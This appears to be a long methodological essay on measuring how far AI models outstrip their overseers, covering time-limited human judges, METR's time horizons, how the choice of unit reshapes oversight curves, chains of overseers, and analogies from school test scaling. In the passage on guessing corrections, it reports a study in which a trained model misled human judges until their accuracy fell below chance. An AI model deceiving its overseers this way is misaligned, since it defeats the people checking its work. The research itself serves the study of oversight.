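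The time limit has to be realistic. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), law students checked debt-collection cases for defects, with or without an AI assistant. They had 10 minutes per case, whereas court staff average about four. The researchers point out that people working alone might not manage a thorough review in four minutes, so the assistant might have helped people catch more defects under the shorter limit. It might also have saved less time, because both groups would have used the full four minutes. Testing both limits would have shown whether the limit made these differences, but it would have required more participants.

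Time limits also work well when everything the judge needs is in the material. In *Counting the Bandages*, 16 wrong figures got through, and each time the reviewer had not looked at any line that exposed the error. The reviewers failed because they didn't check enough, not because they lacked knowledge. On a task like this, an experimenter can weaken a judge by limiting how much the judge checks. The story questions are probably close to this kind of task for human judges, because nearly all the information is in the story and readers without a time limit do very well. Questions about graduate-level physics would be a poor choice, because a person without the training would soon stop improving and would still score low.

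A third use is to compare two oversight methods under the same limit, with judges assigned to the methods at random. The experimenter can then say which method works better for people with five minutes, without claiming that they represent anyone else. The ranking could still change for judges who have more time and less knowledge, especially if one method takes longer to use.

Researchers who want to use hurried experts as substitutes for novices can first test whether an oversight method helps both groups equally. They would choose a time limit at which the experts score the same as unhurried novices, then give both groups the method and compare their gains. If accuracy is around 65%, detecting a 10-point difference between the gains takes about 700 verdicts in each of four conditions (experts and novices, each with and without the method). At half an hour per verdict, the novices' 1,400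 verdicts alone would take 700 hours. A quicker check is to compare the types of error each group misses. If the novices miss mostly errors of knowledge and the experts mostly errors of attention, no time limit will make one group a good model of the other.

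## Can a model's ability be stated in human working time?

Working time can measure tasks as well as workers. If software professionals typically need two hours for tasks of a certain kind, and a model completes half of them, the model has a 50% *time horizon* of two hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in 2025.

### From timed people to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. One of the shortest was to pick out a shell script from four file names, which takes a person 3 seconds. One of the longest was to speed up a trading program by writing code for a graphics card, which takes 8 hours. They calculated each model's horizon in three steps:

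1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. A logistic curve is fitted to the model's success rate against the logarithm of *t*.

The curve gives the model's chance of success, *p*:

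*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and the slope β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty, except that people's working times set the difficulty in advance.

The task length at which the model succeeds with any other probability *p* is

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

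Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6, close to the slope METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 70% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 30% |

The 80% horizon is only 48 minutes, a tenth of the eight-hour 50% horizon. The 50% is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for example, that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

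Horizons have grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a news report on the results, which says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

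### A horizon is not a time budget

A time-limited judge's *budget* is the number of minutes they may work, whereas a horizon is the length of the tasks a worker can handle, however long the worker takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may well finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two.

That model's eight-hour horizon is 60 times as long as the time budget of a judge who gets eight minutes, but the model is not 60 times as skilled as the judge. The ratio compares how difficult the model's tasks are with how long the judge is allowed to work. The judge also has a horizon, which could be well over an hour without the time limit.

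Suppose we treat the judge as someone who has to *do* each task within eight minutes. They would run out of time on about half of the tasks that typically take eight minutes, so their horizon is at most about eight minutes. The two horizons now differ by a factor of 60, which is still a ratio of task lengths. If both curves had a slope of 0.6, the gap in log-odds would be 0.6 × ln 60, or about 2.5. The model's odds of success on any task would be about 12 times the judge's, a lead of roughly 430 Elo points. In practice, the judge's curve would be much steeper, because hardly anyone finishes a two-hour task in eight minutes. The gap would therefore depend on which task the experimenter chose.

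The judge's job is to check the model's work. If the model has rewritten a program to run 30 times faster, the judge can time both versions within eight minutes and will usually reach the right verdict. If the model has explained why a large system keeps crashing, the judge may do little better than guessing in that time. The judge might be right 95% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second, even though the model's time horizon and the judge's time limit are the same in both.

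Ratios of working time do make sense when both times are spent on the same job. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so people were 1.8 times as fast with the newer model on this task.

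### Where people fall on the scale

METR's testers attempted the same tasks as the models, so a success curve and a time horizon can be calculated for them too. On the longer tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. A 2026 forum analysis of METR's data, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, estimates the testers' 50% horizon at 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5.

People fail half of the tasks that "take people 98 minutes" because a task's length is based on how long the successful testers took, while the horizon depends on how many testers succeeded. The fitted human curve gives about 30% success on eight-hour tasks. Although eight hours sounds like an ordinary day's work, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on half of such tasks, which puts it well ahead of METR's testers at that length.

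The 98-minute figure probably understates what these people could do. METR (2026) explains that testers often failed for reasons largely unrelated to the task, and according to the forum analysis, METR also thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. An overseer whose job depends on the result might persist for longer.

METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates task lengths, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, after 1 hour and 4 hours, and three give up. METR would record 2 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If each of the other three would have needed 8 hours, the geometric mean for all five would be 4.6 hours, and a model that completed half of such tasks would have a horizon more than twice as long as the one METR would report.

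*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for people's failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10%. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon in hours. The size of the correction depends on why people failed, because an attempt that ended in a computer crash, unlike one abandoned because the task was too hard, isn't evidence that the task is long.

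The choice of people to time can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues timed two groups on fixes to METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates matched what their horizons predicted only when task length was measured in contractors' time. An overseer who reviews changes to a familiar program is more like a maintainer, so a model with an eight-hour horizon in contractors' time may be doing work that this overseer could do in 27 to 96 minutes.

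### Where the human and model curves cross

A success rate of 50% is an arbitrary standard, and people don't meet it on long tasks either. The forum analysis proposes a different horizon: the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of METR's testers. If *h*ₘ and βₘ describe the model's curve and *h*ₚ and βₚ the people's, the curves cross at the length *t* given by

ln *t* = (βₘ ln *h*ₘ − βₚ ln *h*ₚ) / (βₘ − βₚ)

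GPT-5 was more reliable than the human testers on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. No single number can express the gap between them, because its direction depends on the length of the task.

The crossing-point horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But the crossing-point formula divides by the difference between two slopes, so when the slopes are close, small changes in either one can change the result greatly. The analysis also includes the same calculation for hypothetical testers who succeed more often on long tasks.

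| Human comparison group | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's testers (22% success on 16-hour tasks) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes |
| Imaginary stronger testers (50% success) | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes |

The longest horizon in the table is more than 800,000 years, which, according to the analysis, should not be taken literally. With the stronger testers, Claude's horizon falls to about half an hour and the ranking of the two models reverses.

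Each time the task length doubles, the testers' log-odds of success fall by 0.38 and Claude's fall by 0.40. With those rounded slopes, the two curves cross at a task length of about 240 billion minutes. If Claude's log-odds fell by 0.42 instead, with the same 50% horizon, the curves would cross at about 8 million minutes.

A model can also get a shallow slope by failing easy tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable on short tasks than earlier OpenAI models. Careless mistakes can therefore improve a model's crossing point. Comparing models with people's actual success rates is a good idea, but the human data are too weak to support the trend.

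### How much the ordinary horizon moves

The 50% horizon is steadier, but METR's revisions have still changed it a lot. In January 2026, METR replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. The horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. As a result, GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as the older model's to 59 times as long. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. An oversight study that used horizons to measure the gap between these two models would have had to recalculate it.

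The data are weakest for long tasks. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In a note from March 2026, METR calculated that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed times, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length has been overestimated.

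Earlier that month, METR had corrected a statistical mistake that made every model's curve too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The forum analysis predates the correction, and its crossing points depend heavily on the slopes of those curves. The March note tried other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
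| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

Counting every short task as a success can only improve the model's record, yet it shortens the 50% horizon by three hours. This happens because failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The same change almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are still about ten times too long, because they ignore how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty.

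METR also compared how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the best one gave every model the same slope. This is encouraging for a common scale because, with equal slopes, a given ratio between two models' horizons corresponds to the same difference in log-odds on every task. The comparison with people remains unsettled because their curve was shallower than those of most models.

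Multiplying human time by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

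### Doing a task and checking it

A program can score the results of METR's main tasks, so METR's time horizons describe work that is easy to check once someone has written that program. Oversight is hardest where no such program exists. The November update added some tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring arguments is close to what a judge does, so a long horizon in software is poor evidence that a model would make a good overseer.

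Horizons may also be much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that 80% horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extrapolated these horizons from the Epoch index instead of using METR's measurements, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. But Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

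Checking can take a long time without being a long task in METR's sense. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and treats a search for a few items in a huge text the same way. Finding unrelated mistakes in 10,000 lines of code may take one reviewer a week, but many people could share the work, whereas the search for a flaw in the overall design is harder to divide.

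Researchers could measure overseers by a *checking horizon*. They would time people checking answers already known to be right or wrong to establish how long each check takes. An overseer's checking horizon would be the length of check at which their verdicts were right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and perfection. Suppose two tasks each take eight hours to do, but one result takes ten minutes to check and the other takes five hours. An overseer with a one-hour checking horizon would probably judge the first result well and the second badly. The horizon of the model that did the work couldn't reflect this difference, because it is based on how long tasks take to do.

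The model's horizon does indicate how long the most laborious check would take, in which a person redoes the work and compares the results. For an eight-hour task, this takes a typical contractor a working day, if the contractor succeeds at all. If each task takes a week, a reviewer with 100 hours a month could redo only two such tasks a month. The rest would need a quicker check, and METR's horizon doesn't measure how long that would take or how often it would be right.

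## How does the choice of unit change the shape of an oversight curve?

In an invented example, an experimenter gives a person 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 minutes to check each of a model's answers. The person and the model are evenly matched at 16 minutes, and each halving of the time puts the person another 100 Elo points behind. Elo's formula converts these gaps into the success rates in the last column.

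| Time per answer | Gap in Elo points | Gap in missing minutes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 400 | 15 | 9% |
| 2 minutes | 300 | 14 | 15% |
| 4 minutes | 200 | 12 | 24% |
| 8 minutes | 100 | 8 | 36% |
| 16 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The third column gives the gap as the number of minutes by which the person falls short of 16. Both units put the five conditions in the same order, but the graphs look very different. Plotted against Elo points, success drops by 14 percentage points over the first 100 and by only 6 over the last 100, so the curve flattens. Plotted against missing minutes, success drops by 14 percentage points over the first 8 minutes and by 6 in the single minute between 14 and 15, so the curve steepens sharply at the end. A reader who saw only the Elo graph might think that oversight degrades gently as the gap widens, whereas the graph in minutes might lead them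 to expect a collapse.

The value of extra time is just as ambiguous.

| Change in time | Gain in success rate | Gain per extra minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 minutes | 6 points | 6.0 points |
| 2 to 4 minutes | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 to 8 minutes | 12 points | 3.0 points |
| 8 to 16 minutes | 14 points | 1.8 points |

Whether extra time brings diminishing returns depends on the unit of time, because each extra minute adds less than the one before, while each doubling adds more than the previous doubling.

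The same thing happens with any data. Let *S* be the curve that gives the success rate at each gap *x*, and let *u* = *h*(*x*) be an *order-preserving rescaling* of the gap, meaning that *h* is any function that always increases. The curve *S*(*h*⁻¹(*u*)) converts the new unit back to the old one and then applies *S*, so it predicts the same success rate for every condition and fits the data equally well. An experimenter could even define the gap as 50 minus the success rate, which would make the curve a straight line. That would be a poor choice of unit, but the five results don't rule it out.

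An Elo axis can be circular in the same way. If the experimenter computes the rating gap from the same verdicts that give the success rate, the points have to lie on Elo's S-shaped curve, whoever the judge is. The shape is informative only if the ratings come from other data, such as results against other opponents or a general benchmark.

Units matter most when someone extends a curve beyond the data. Success rises from 36% at 8 minutes to 50% at 16 minutes, or 1.75 percentage points per minute. Extending a straight line through those two results gives 78% at 32 minutes. If the axis shows doublings of time instead, a straight line gives 64%.

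### Raw accuracy, log-odds and guessing

The vertical axis also involves a choice of unit. A success rate can be as low as 9% only on tasks where lucky guesses are rare, but many oversight tasks have just two possible answers.

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a judge either knows the answer or picks at random:

corrected accuracy = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Here *a* is the raw accuracy and *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. With two possible answers, *g* is 0.5 and the formula becomes 2*a* − 1. A judge with 75% raw accuracy therefore knows the answer half the time and guesses correctly on half of the rest.

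The next table converts the example to a two-answer task by treating the original success rates as the share of answers the judge knows.

| Time | Raw accuracy | Log-odds of raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Log-odds of corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 54.5% | 0.18 | 9% | −2.30 |
| 2 minutes | 57.5% | 0.30 | 15% | −1.73 |
| 4 minutes | 62.0% | 0.49 | 24% | −1.15 |
| 8 minutes | 68.0% | 0.75 | 36% | −0.58 |
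| 16 minutes | 75.0% | 1.10 | 50% | 0 |

Correcting for guessing alone doubles every gain, so the curve keeps its bend. In the last column, which combines the correction with log-odds, every doubling of time adds the same 0.58, so the curve against doublings is straight. In the third column, which uses log-odds without the correction, the gain per doubling nearly triples, from 0.12 to about 0.35.

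The choice of vertical axis can also reverse a conclusion about who benefits more from an oversight method. Suppose a method raises a weak judge's accuracy on two-answer questions from 60% to 72% and a strong judge's from 85% to 93%.

| Measure | Weak judge's gain | Strong judge's gain | Who gains more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 12 points | 8 points | Weak judge |
| Log-odds | 0.54 | 0.85 | Strong judge |
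| Log-odds after correction for guessing | 1.15 | 0.97 | Weak judge |

Researchers often want to know whether a method helps most when the capability gap is large. Here the answer depends on the unit on the vertical axis, so the data don't support a strong claim either way.

The correction for guessing can fail. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges gave wrong verdicts on 58.5% of two-answer questions after the model's training, which is a raw accuracy of 41.5% and a corrected accuracy of −17%. The corrected figure is meant to estimate the share of questions whose answers the judges knew, which can't be negative. It fell below zero because the correction assumes that judges who don't know the answer guess at random, but the model had misled these judges. A negative success rate also has no log-odds, so the study's most worrying result couldn't be plotted on a graph with corrected log-odds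 on the vertical axis.

Results just above chance are also a problem. With 100 verdicts, an accuracy of 54.5% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Correcting for chance doubles both the margin above chance and the error, giving 9% with a standard error of about 10 points. The lower end of that range is negative, so it can't be plotted on a log-odds axis.

### Which conclusions survive a change of unit?

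Some results don't depend on the horizontal unit. If everyone applies the same order-preserving rescaling to the gap, these stay the same:

- which conditions have the larger gap;
- whether success rises or falls as the gap widens;
- which of two oversight methods works better in a given condition, and between which conditions their curves cross.

Changing the unit can change both the curve's slope and the direction in which it bends. A "400-point gap" means nothing unless the scale is named, because the same overseer and model could be 15 minutes apart on a scale measured in time. Changing the unit on the vertical axis preserves the order of success rates on a single task, but it can change which of two gains is larger.

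These assurances apply only to rescaling the *gap*. If researchers instead rescale *capability* and then subtract, they can change the order of the gaps. Two invented pairs illustrate this, with capability expressed as a time horizon.

| | Overseer | Overseen model | Gap in hours | Gap in doublings | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Pair 2 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 8 | 1 | 60% |

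The pair with the larger gap in doublings has the lower success rate. Switching to hours reverses the direction of the effect because the other pair then has the larger gap, even though both units rank all four parties identically.

This can't happen if one party stays fixed. When the same model faces a series of overseers, a weaker overseer is further behind it in any unit. An experiment that varies only one side therefore supports firmer conclusions than one that mixes pairs from different parts of the scale. Carro and colleagues, for example, used one debater throughout. They could be wrong about how far their human judges were behind the debater, but if the humans were the weakest judges, they would be the weakest in any unit.

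### Chains of overseers

The estimates for chains of overseers are an example of a calculation that relies on equal distances. In the scheme that Engels and colleagues analyse, each overseen model then oversees the next model, and the chain succeeds only if every link does.

Let Δ be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, and let *n* be the number of links. Each overseen model is Δ/*n* general points above its overseer. Let *D* be the final model's task rating minus the first overseer's, and let *m*G and *m*H be the number of task points that overseers and overseen models gain per general point. The two task ratings in link *j* are

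*G*ⱼ = (*j* − 1) × *m*G × Δ/*n*

*H*ⱼ = *D* − *m*H × Δ + *j* × *m*H × Δ/*n*

and the chance that the chain succeeds is the product of the links' chances:

*P*(*n*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where *p*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H*ⱼ − *G*ⱼ) / 400))

Engels and colleagues compute this for 1 to 20 links and pick the best number. A longer chain has easier links but more chances to fail. In some of their theoretical settings, adding links raises the log-odds of success from −3 to 3, or from about 5% to 95%. In others, where the overseen model has the advantage at equal general ratings, a single link is best. This calculation produces their estimates for a 400-point gap, which range from 9.4% in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate.

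Multiplying every general rating by a constant changes none of this. If the ratings double, the gap Δ doubles from 400 to 800, but each general point corresponds to half as many task points, so *m*G and *m*H halve. The formulas contain only the products *m*G × Δ and *m*H × Δ, which stay the same, so every link's chance of success and the best number of links don't change either.

Uneven stretching is different because equal steps on the new scale select different models. Suppose both slopes are 1, Δ is 400 and *D* is 100. With a single link, the first overseer would beat the final model 36% of the time. With two links, the intermediate model is at 200 on the original scale. A rating proportional to the cube root of the original keeps the models in the same order, but the model halfway along it scored only 50 on the original scale, so the second link must cover a gap of 350.

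| Links | Success with equal steps on the original scale | Success with equal steps on the cube-root scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 41% | 35% |
| 3 | 38% | 33% |
| 4 | 33% | 30% |

The best number of links falls from two to one, even though no model's skill at the game has changed. A planner who trusted the second scale would leave out intermediate overseers that would have helped.

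Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the straight line between general and task ratings is a simplification. Using the Epoch index instead of Chatbot Arena as the general scale would probably stretch some parts of the scale more than others, so the four estimates could change even if the game results stayed the same.

An organisation can avoid the problem by dropping the requirement of equal steps. It would measure how often each of its models can successfully oversee each of the others, then choose the chain whose success rates have the highest product. This calculation doesn't use the general scale, but it needs results for every link, including the one with the strongest model. A general scale is appealing because it offers estimates before anyone has those results.

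In three of Engels and colleagues' four games, overseers gain more task points than overseen models from the same improvement in general rating. This finding is more robust than the estimates for chains. Stretching the general scale moves a model's plotted points for both roles sideways by the same amount, so whichever role gains more task points between two given models still gains more.

The ranking of the four games depends on the vertical axis, though. Engels and colleagues note that guessing succeeds in half of all debates but almost never in the other games. If the chain has a single link, correcting Debate's 51.7% for guessing leaves 3.4%, which moves it from first place to last. If it has two links, random judges would get through both only 25% of the time, so 51.7% would be well above chance. Comparing the games therefore requires stating how many links each figure assumes and how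 often guessing succeeds.

### Steady progress and exponential progress can be the same thing

Doubts about a capability scale apply to every gap measured on it. Charts of AI progress show how serious these doubts can be. Models appear to improve by fairly steady amounts on the Epoch index, while progress shoots upwards on METR's chart of time horizons. The two charts show largely the same progress on different vertical axes.

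Suppose that four models appear six months apart.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

The index rises in a straight line and the horizon grows exponentially, but either row can be calculated from the other. The logarithm of the horizon also rises in a straight line. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but the Epoch index predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well.

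METR's formula uses the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability. Converting that logarithm to minutes or hours turns steady growth into exponential growth.

In METR's data, people did take much longer over the tasks that models found hard, which supports the exponential picture. But the exponential may reflect how people solve problems as much as it reflects AI, because the time a person needs tends to multiply as problems get harder. An expert may solve in 10 seconds a crossword clue that takes a beginner 10 minutes, but few would conclude that the expert is 60 times as good at crosswords.

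Treating hours as equal units of capability also has the strange consequence that a single update, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. METR's 50% horizons for the two models were 293 and 719 minutes, a difference of 426 minutes. The 719-minute figure is very uncertain, but any exponential trend will eventually produce comparisons like this. On a logarithmic scale, the same update is 1.3 doublings, a large but unremarkable step.

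That favours the logarithm but doesn't show that it is right. The most sceptical position is that general capability has no correct unit. A score measures general capability only if it reflects the skill being tested and that skill reflects capability in the wider sense. Loose connections are enough to rank overseers and models, but measuring the distances between them requires both connections to be almost exact. A typist who manages 80 words a minute is twice as fast as one who manages 40, but not necessarily twice as good a secretary.

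This objection also applies to the Epoch index. The distances it gives between models depend on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a curve of any rising shape, the scores would establish only the order of the models.

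The choice of tests can also change the slope of a trend partway through. Progress on both the index and the time horizon seems to speed up in about 2024, but the two may not be independent evidence of faster progress in capability. Benchmark makers were introducing many harder reasoning tests at the time, and METR's collection changes from very short tasks to longer ones at about the level models had reached. If the newer and longer tasks separate models more sharply, both measures could speed up even if capability did not. However, the new reasoning models of 2024 may well have caused a real acceleration.

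The sceptical argument may prove too pessimistic in the long run. Early thermometers had similar faults. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between. Physicists eventually found a theory of heat that supplied an absolute scale. Hernández-Orallo hopes to do something similar for AI by basing a unit, the bit, on a theory of search.

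Even so, a true zero doesn't determine which unit should measure progress. Each bit doubles the search required, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 73 bits over Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a ratio of 2⁷³, or about nine sextillion, in search effort. Hernández-Orallo treats bits as the natural measure of progress, but search effort also has a true zero. The abilities correlate at 0.76 with the Epoch index, which is encouraging about what the test measures but doesn't show whether the distances on either scale are right.

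### The same dispute over school tests

Education researchers have argued about these questions for decades because they want to know how much pupils learn and whether gaps between groups widen. In an invented example of the difficulty, one pupil scores 16 and another 25, and a few years later they score 49 and 64.

| Scale | Earlier gap | Later gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 9 | 15 | The gap has grown |
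| Square roots of the scores | 1 | 1 | The gap is unchanged |
| Logarithms (base 2) of the scores | 0.64 | 0.39 | The gap has shrunk |

All three scales rank the four results in the same order. If the pupils were an overseer and a model, the question would be whether models are getting further ahead of the people who supervise them.

Changing the unit has a large effect in real data. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, applied order-preserving rescalings to reading scores from two large American surveys. In one survey, the gap between black and white children grew from kindergarten to third grade on the original scale but shrank on other plausible scales. In the other, plausible rescalings greatly reduced the gap's growth.

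Ordinary scales can also produce results like these. *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning* (Briggs, Weeks and Wiley, 2008) built eight scales from the same answers to Colorado's reading tests. The scales differed in three technical choices, such as whether all questions were assumed to have the same discrimination, and each was defensible. The average pupil's progress between third and fifth grade ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 log-odds units a year, depending on the scale.

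Comparisons between schools held up better. Estimates of how much schools had contributed to their pupils' progress correlated at 0.79 or more for every pair of scales, and usually well above 0.9. But that agreement wasn't enough for decisions with a cutoff. In fourth grade, 271 of 941 schools were classified as above average on one scale, but only 207 on another. An AI company that required overseers to be within a fixed distance in capability of the models they check would have the same problem with overseers near the limit.

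Well-made scales can use units of different sizes. Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, simulates two school grades whose average abilities differ by 0.8 log-odds units. Thurstone's 1925 method, which is based on the normal curve, gives a difference of 0.34 standard deviations for the same pupils. Both figures are correct on their own scales, but a reader who took them for the same unit would think the gap had more than halved.

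If no scale is uniquely right, people may be tempted to choose one that gives the answer they expect. *Using Learning Progressions to Design Vertical Scales that Support Coherent Inferences* (Briggs and Peck, 2015) describes how contractors in Arizona stretched a reading scale so that average scores would rise from each grade to the next, even though pupils in some of the higher grades had done slightly worse than those in the grade below on questions given to both.

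Briggs and Peck's remedy is to use separate scales for particular skills, such as reasoning about proportions, based on research into how children acquire them. They point out that of the ten content areas in the American mathematics standards for grades 3 to 8, only geometry appears in every grade, so anyone who says that a pupil's "mathematics" grew twice as much in one year as in another is comparing different subjects. An oversight study could likewise measure the ability to find errors in proofs, and make no claim about capability in general. This makes it clearer what the distances refer to, but researchers still have to show that the distances are equal.

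Another remedy is to tie the scale to an outcome that already has a unit. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, converted test scores into the amount of education that children with those scores went on to complete. The unadjusted Black-White gap grew rapidly in the early school years, but on the new scale, after a correction for measurement error, it was large and roughly constant. This result measures the gap in terms of later schooling, and a scale tied to later earnings might give a different result.

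### Log-odds as a unit of winning

An oversight scale can be tied to an outcome such as winning. The Elo scale is tied to winning, which gives it a stronger case than most scales for having equal units. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and A beats C 76% of the time. Ratings of 200, 100 and 0 fit all three results, because a gap of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning and a gap of 200 means a 76% chance.

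If we squeeze the top of the scale so that the ratings become 150, 100 and 0, the order stays the same, but the 64% chance now corresponds to a gap of 50 in one place and 100 in another. No formula based only on the difference between ratings can give both results. If we require that equal gaps mean equal chances of winning, and that gaps add up, the ratings are fixed except for the zero point and the size of the unit.

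This answers the objection that every unit is arbitrary, but it requires results from several players, since one judge and one model provide only a single gap, and those results must fit the formula. Item response models rest on the same kind of claim about test scores. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) agrees that they can produce an interval scale under the right conditions, but warns that the literature contains contradictory statements about the properties of these scales.

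The Elo scale, however, measures the odds of winning a particular game. A judge who gains 100 points multiplies their odds of a correct verdict by 1.8 against every opponent, but hasn't necessarily become 1.8 times as perceptive.

Nor are equal steps in log-odds equally valuable to the people who rely on the overseer. Suppose an organisation checks 1,000 answers a month.

| Improvement in success rate | Gain in log-odds | Wrong verdicts prevented per month |
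|---|---|---|
| 50% to 91% | 2.3 | About 410 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.3 | 9 |

If every wrong verdict does the same amount of harm, the first improvement is worth about 45 times as much as the second, and the error rate is a better vertical axis than log-odds. If a single wrong verdict could be catastrophic, the organisation may never be able to operate with a 9% error rate, and only the second improvement would bring the risk close to an acceptable level. Which case applies depends on the harm that wrong verdicts do, which can't be derived from the mathematics of winning.

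Researchers can still test whether a unit is useful for prediction. In the opening example, they could fit a straight line to the results from 1 to 8 minutes and use it to predict the result at 16. With log-odds plotted against doublings of time, the line predicts exactly 50%. A line through the 4-minute and 8-minute results, plotted against plain minutes, predicts 60%. Doublings fit the invented data better because Elo's formula generated the data, but either unit could fit real data better. If a simple curve in one unit keeps predicting the results for new judges and new time limits, researchers have some reason to trust that unit, even if nobody can prove that it measures capability in equal steps.

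## Is the difference between two ratings enough to predict oversight?

An oversight curve depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so it gives the same prediction for every judge and model with the same gap. If a judge rated 1000 gives correct verdicts 24% of the time against a model rated 1200, a judge rated 1600 should also be correct 24% of the time against a model rated 1800. If this assumption, the *gap account*, holds, researchers could test an oversight method on small models and apply the result to far more capable ones.

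Elo's formula takes the gap account for granted when the ratings come from the oversight task itself. With a general rating, the gap account needs a further condition. As before, *m*G and *m*H are the task points that judges and overseen models gain per general point. If both parties improve by *L* general points, the gap between them stays the same, but the judge's lead on the task changes by

(*m*G − *m*H) × *L*

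This is zero only if the two slopes are equal. In the invented example below, judges and models both start with a task rating of 0 at a general rating of 1200, and the model is always 200 general points ahead.

| General ratings of judge and model | Success if judges gain 1 task point per general point and models 0.5 | Success if judges gain 0.5 and models 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 and 1400 | 36% | 24% |
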